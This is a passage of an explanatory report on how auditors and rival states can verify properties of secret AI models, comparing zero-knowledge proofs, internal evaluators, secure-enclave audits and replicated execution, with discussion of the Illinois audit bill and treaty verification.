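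Six technology companies also agreed to external auditors in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company may offer its auditor a proof, but nobody can compel it to.

### Proofs compared with access

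An auditor can examine a secret model in several ways, which differ in what the auditor can find and who can rely on the result.

| Method | What the auditor can find | Who can rely on the result | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether a statement fixed in advance is true | Anyone with the commitment and the statement | The cryptography and the circuit |
| Evaluator inside the company | Answers to new questions, from the weights, documents and staff | The evaluator and those who trust it | The evaluator's independence and the company's openness |
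| Audit in a secure enclave | The results of approved programs | Anyone who can check the attestation | The chip, its manufacturer and its physical security |
| Two-party computation | One agreed result | The two parties | That both follow the protocol, unless they add further checks |
| Replicated execution | Whether several providers get the same result | Anyone who trusts at least one provider | That one provider is honest |

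*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) includes replicated execution in its comparison. In this method, several providers run the same computation. If two of them disagree, a referee looks for the first step where their results differ and recomputes only that step. By repeatedly halving the range, the referee can find that step among a million in about 20 comparisons. But every provider needs the weights, so this method suits a developer that wants to convince customers and doesn't need to hide its model.

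An evaluator inside the company can find much more than a proof shows. If a model refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test, a proof can establish that score, but an evaluator with the weights can also fine-tune a copy on a few dozen examples and see whether the refusals disappear. The evaluator can also follow up a strange answer with new prompts, while a developer making a proof only has to answer the question agreed in advance.

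Much of the Illinois audit concerns how the developer operates rather than the model's weights. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to enforce them. The framework also covers how the developer secures its weights, responds to incidents and reviews risks before deploying a model. Auditors examine these practices by reading records and talking to staff.

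But the evaluator depends on the company to show it the right model. A commitment helps with this even if nobody makes a property proof. The evaluator can compute C from the weights it tested and publish C with its findings. Checks on live responses can then use the same C to show whether customers are getting the tested model. This cryptographically links a human evaluation, which can cover more than a property proof, to the model in use without requiring a proof of every test.

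### Audits inside a secure machine

A secure enclave lets an auditor run tests on a model without getting a copy of the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this with confidential computing, the hardware protection described earlier. The developer supplies its encrypted model and the auditor supplies its encrypted tests. Both parties inspect the program in advance, the hardware runs it, and a signature confirms that the results came from that program. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software.

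The auditor can also keep its tests secret, which is not possible with a zero-knowledge proof because the developer has to run the model on the prompts itself. The program protects the developer by returning very little information, perhaps only "pass" or "fail".

Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for an audit between rivals. They propose separate "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides guard. The auditor provides the chips and runs them. The developer controls the room's outer boundary, supervises the staff, and limits how much data can leave. If only 1 MB could leave after each audit, copying out an 810 GB model would take 810,000 audits.

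The cluster runs ordinary programs, so the auditor can add a new test without designing a circuit for it. But the result is harder to share than a published proof, which anyone can check. A third country that had no part in guarding the room would have to trust one of the two sides.

### When secrecy from the auditor is worth its price

The case for zero-knowledge proofs is strongest when the verifier can't be given access to the model's weights. A state is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors examine its most capable model, because a leak could give the rival the same capability. Similarly, a developer might want to show a competitor that it has followed a shared safety rule, but it wouldn't be comfortable giving that competitor access to its weights, even under a confidentiality agreement.

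Public verification is a third case, because a company can't give millions of customers the access it gives an auditor. Under the Illinois bill, the public gets a summary of the audit and a redacted report, and the state agency and attorney general get the same redacted report. A developer that redacts its test scores could publish a proof that each score exceeded an agreed threshold. Readers could check the proof themselves instead of relying only on the auditor's signature.

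None of these reasons applies to an auditor that already has lawful access and a duty of confidentiality. It can run CROWN directly instead of waiting for a proof, then test for properties CROWN doesn't cover. Where a single auditor's finding is enough, supervised access is cheaper and lets the auditor learn more about the model.

### Proofs as evidence in an audit

Scaramuzza and colleagues defend a limited role for proofs. Their framework, ZKMLOps, makes generating and checking proofs part of a company's normal process for developing and running models. In their example, a bank must show an auditor that its credit scores came from an approved model. The bank commits to the model and to a set of approved inputs, then proves that the model produced a given score on one of those inputs. Before certifying compliance, the auditor combines the proof with the rest of its checklist, including evidence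 about which model the bank runs.

Scaramuzza and colleagues agree with the objection that this only moves the trust elsewhere. They claim that with a proof, the auditor no longer has to trust the bank's word about the computation, only the proof system and the software that ties the proof to the right files. That claim is sound for the computation itself, but a proof does not help with the harder question of whether the approved model should have been approved.

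Another objection is that proofs are slow to make. For a model with 110 parameters, Scaramuzza and colleagues measured 594 milliseconds to make a proof, about 126,000 times the 4.7 microseconds it took to run the model without one. They cite overheads of only 1.05 to 2.13 times for enclaves, though on different and much larger models. They reply that proofs suit occasional audits of single results, where the auditor may want to check the evidence again months later without the bank's help. For services that answer many requests, they recommend enclaves or proofs of a random sample.

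Their largest test is less convincing. They report proving times of about 7.8 seconds for five versions of the image classifier MobileNet-v2, with between 0.4 and 3.5 million parameters. The times are nearly identical because the toolkit, ezkl, pads every circuit to a power of two, which made all five the same size. But the largest version needs 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest, and Xue and colleagues measured 9,545 seconds for MobileNet-v2 with the same toolkit. Hardware and settings may explain part of the gap, but someone should check that the circuits covered the whole model before relying on the shorter time.

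Some evidence must also remain reliable for years. The Illinois bill requires a developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. The proof systems that ezkl and several others use depend on problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so a future prover with one could forge a proof. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this risk for audits that matter for five to ten years, and suggest hash-based systems for longer periods, although these have larger proofs that take longer to check. A dated public record would also help by showing that an older proof existed before anyone could have forged it.

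Businesses have begun to use such proofs outside formal regulation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a commercial lending service called Qiro that runs credit-risk models and posts ezkl proofs on a blockchain. Investors can check that the specified model produced the scores and loss estimates, but these are inference proofs, so they would be equally valid if the model badly underestimated losses.

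### Agreements between rival states

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of an international agreement into four tasks:

1. Check that declared training runs and outputs happened as declared.
2. Check that the declared models, data and code have the required properties.
3. Check that known data centres do no large undeclared work.
4. Check that nobody has a large hidden data centre.

Training and inference proofs address the first task, and property proofs address the second. No proof about committed weights addresses the last two, because a state that breaks the agreement will not commit to the model it is hiding. This gap matters because a state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. If proofs catch 99.99% of false declarations but inspectors have only a 50% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will build a hidden data centre rather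 than make a false declaration.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose relying on other evidence: security features in chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A large AI project is hard to hide from its own workforce. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, not counting those at Microsoft. But the workforce could shrink as AI takes over more of the research, and a state could pick a small, loyal team and monitor it.

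Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that hardware is a poor foundation for a treaty. A few companies control the chip designs, and they estimate that new verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and install, against about three years for their own cryptographic design. Their objection is strong for features built into AI chips, which Baker and colleagues also expect to be hard to secure, but weaker for separate devices that inspectors could add to existing machines. The cryptographic design also needs such a device to record traffic on the cables, so both proposals depend on hardware that rival states would have to inspect and trust. They differ mainly in whether the recorded data would be checked with a proof or on a trusted cluster.

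Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also argue that the tools must exist before negotiations begin. Two of the treaties they cite only partly support this. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances in 1987 and added its procedure for handling non-compliance in 1992. Nuclear inspectors gained wider powers in 1997, decades after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States can sign a treaty with modest checks and strengthen those checks later, though until then they may accept only modest limits.

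*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats zero-knowledge proofs and hardware attestation as layers that cover each other's gaps. This works well for a declared model, because a proof can establish the property and attestation can establish which weights the server loaded. But even together they don't reveal a hidden data centre, since both start from what the developer has declared.

Even complete verification would show only that states had kept to the technical rule. Baker and colleagues stress that a limit on training operations or a test score may fail to capture the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given capability. If they halved it every year, then after three years a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations could match one that once needed 8 × 10²⁶, and its developer could still prove that it had stayed below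 a 10²⁶ limit.
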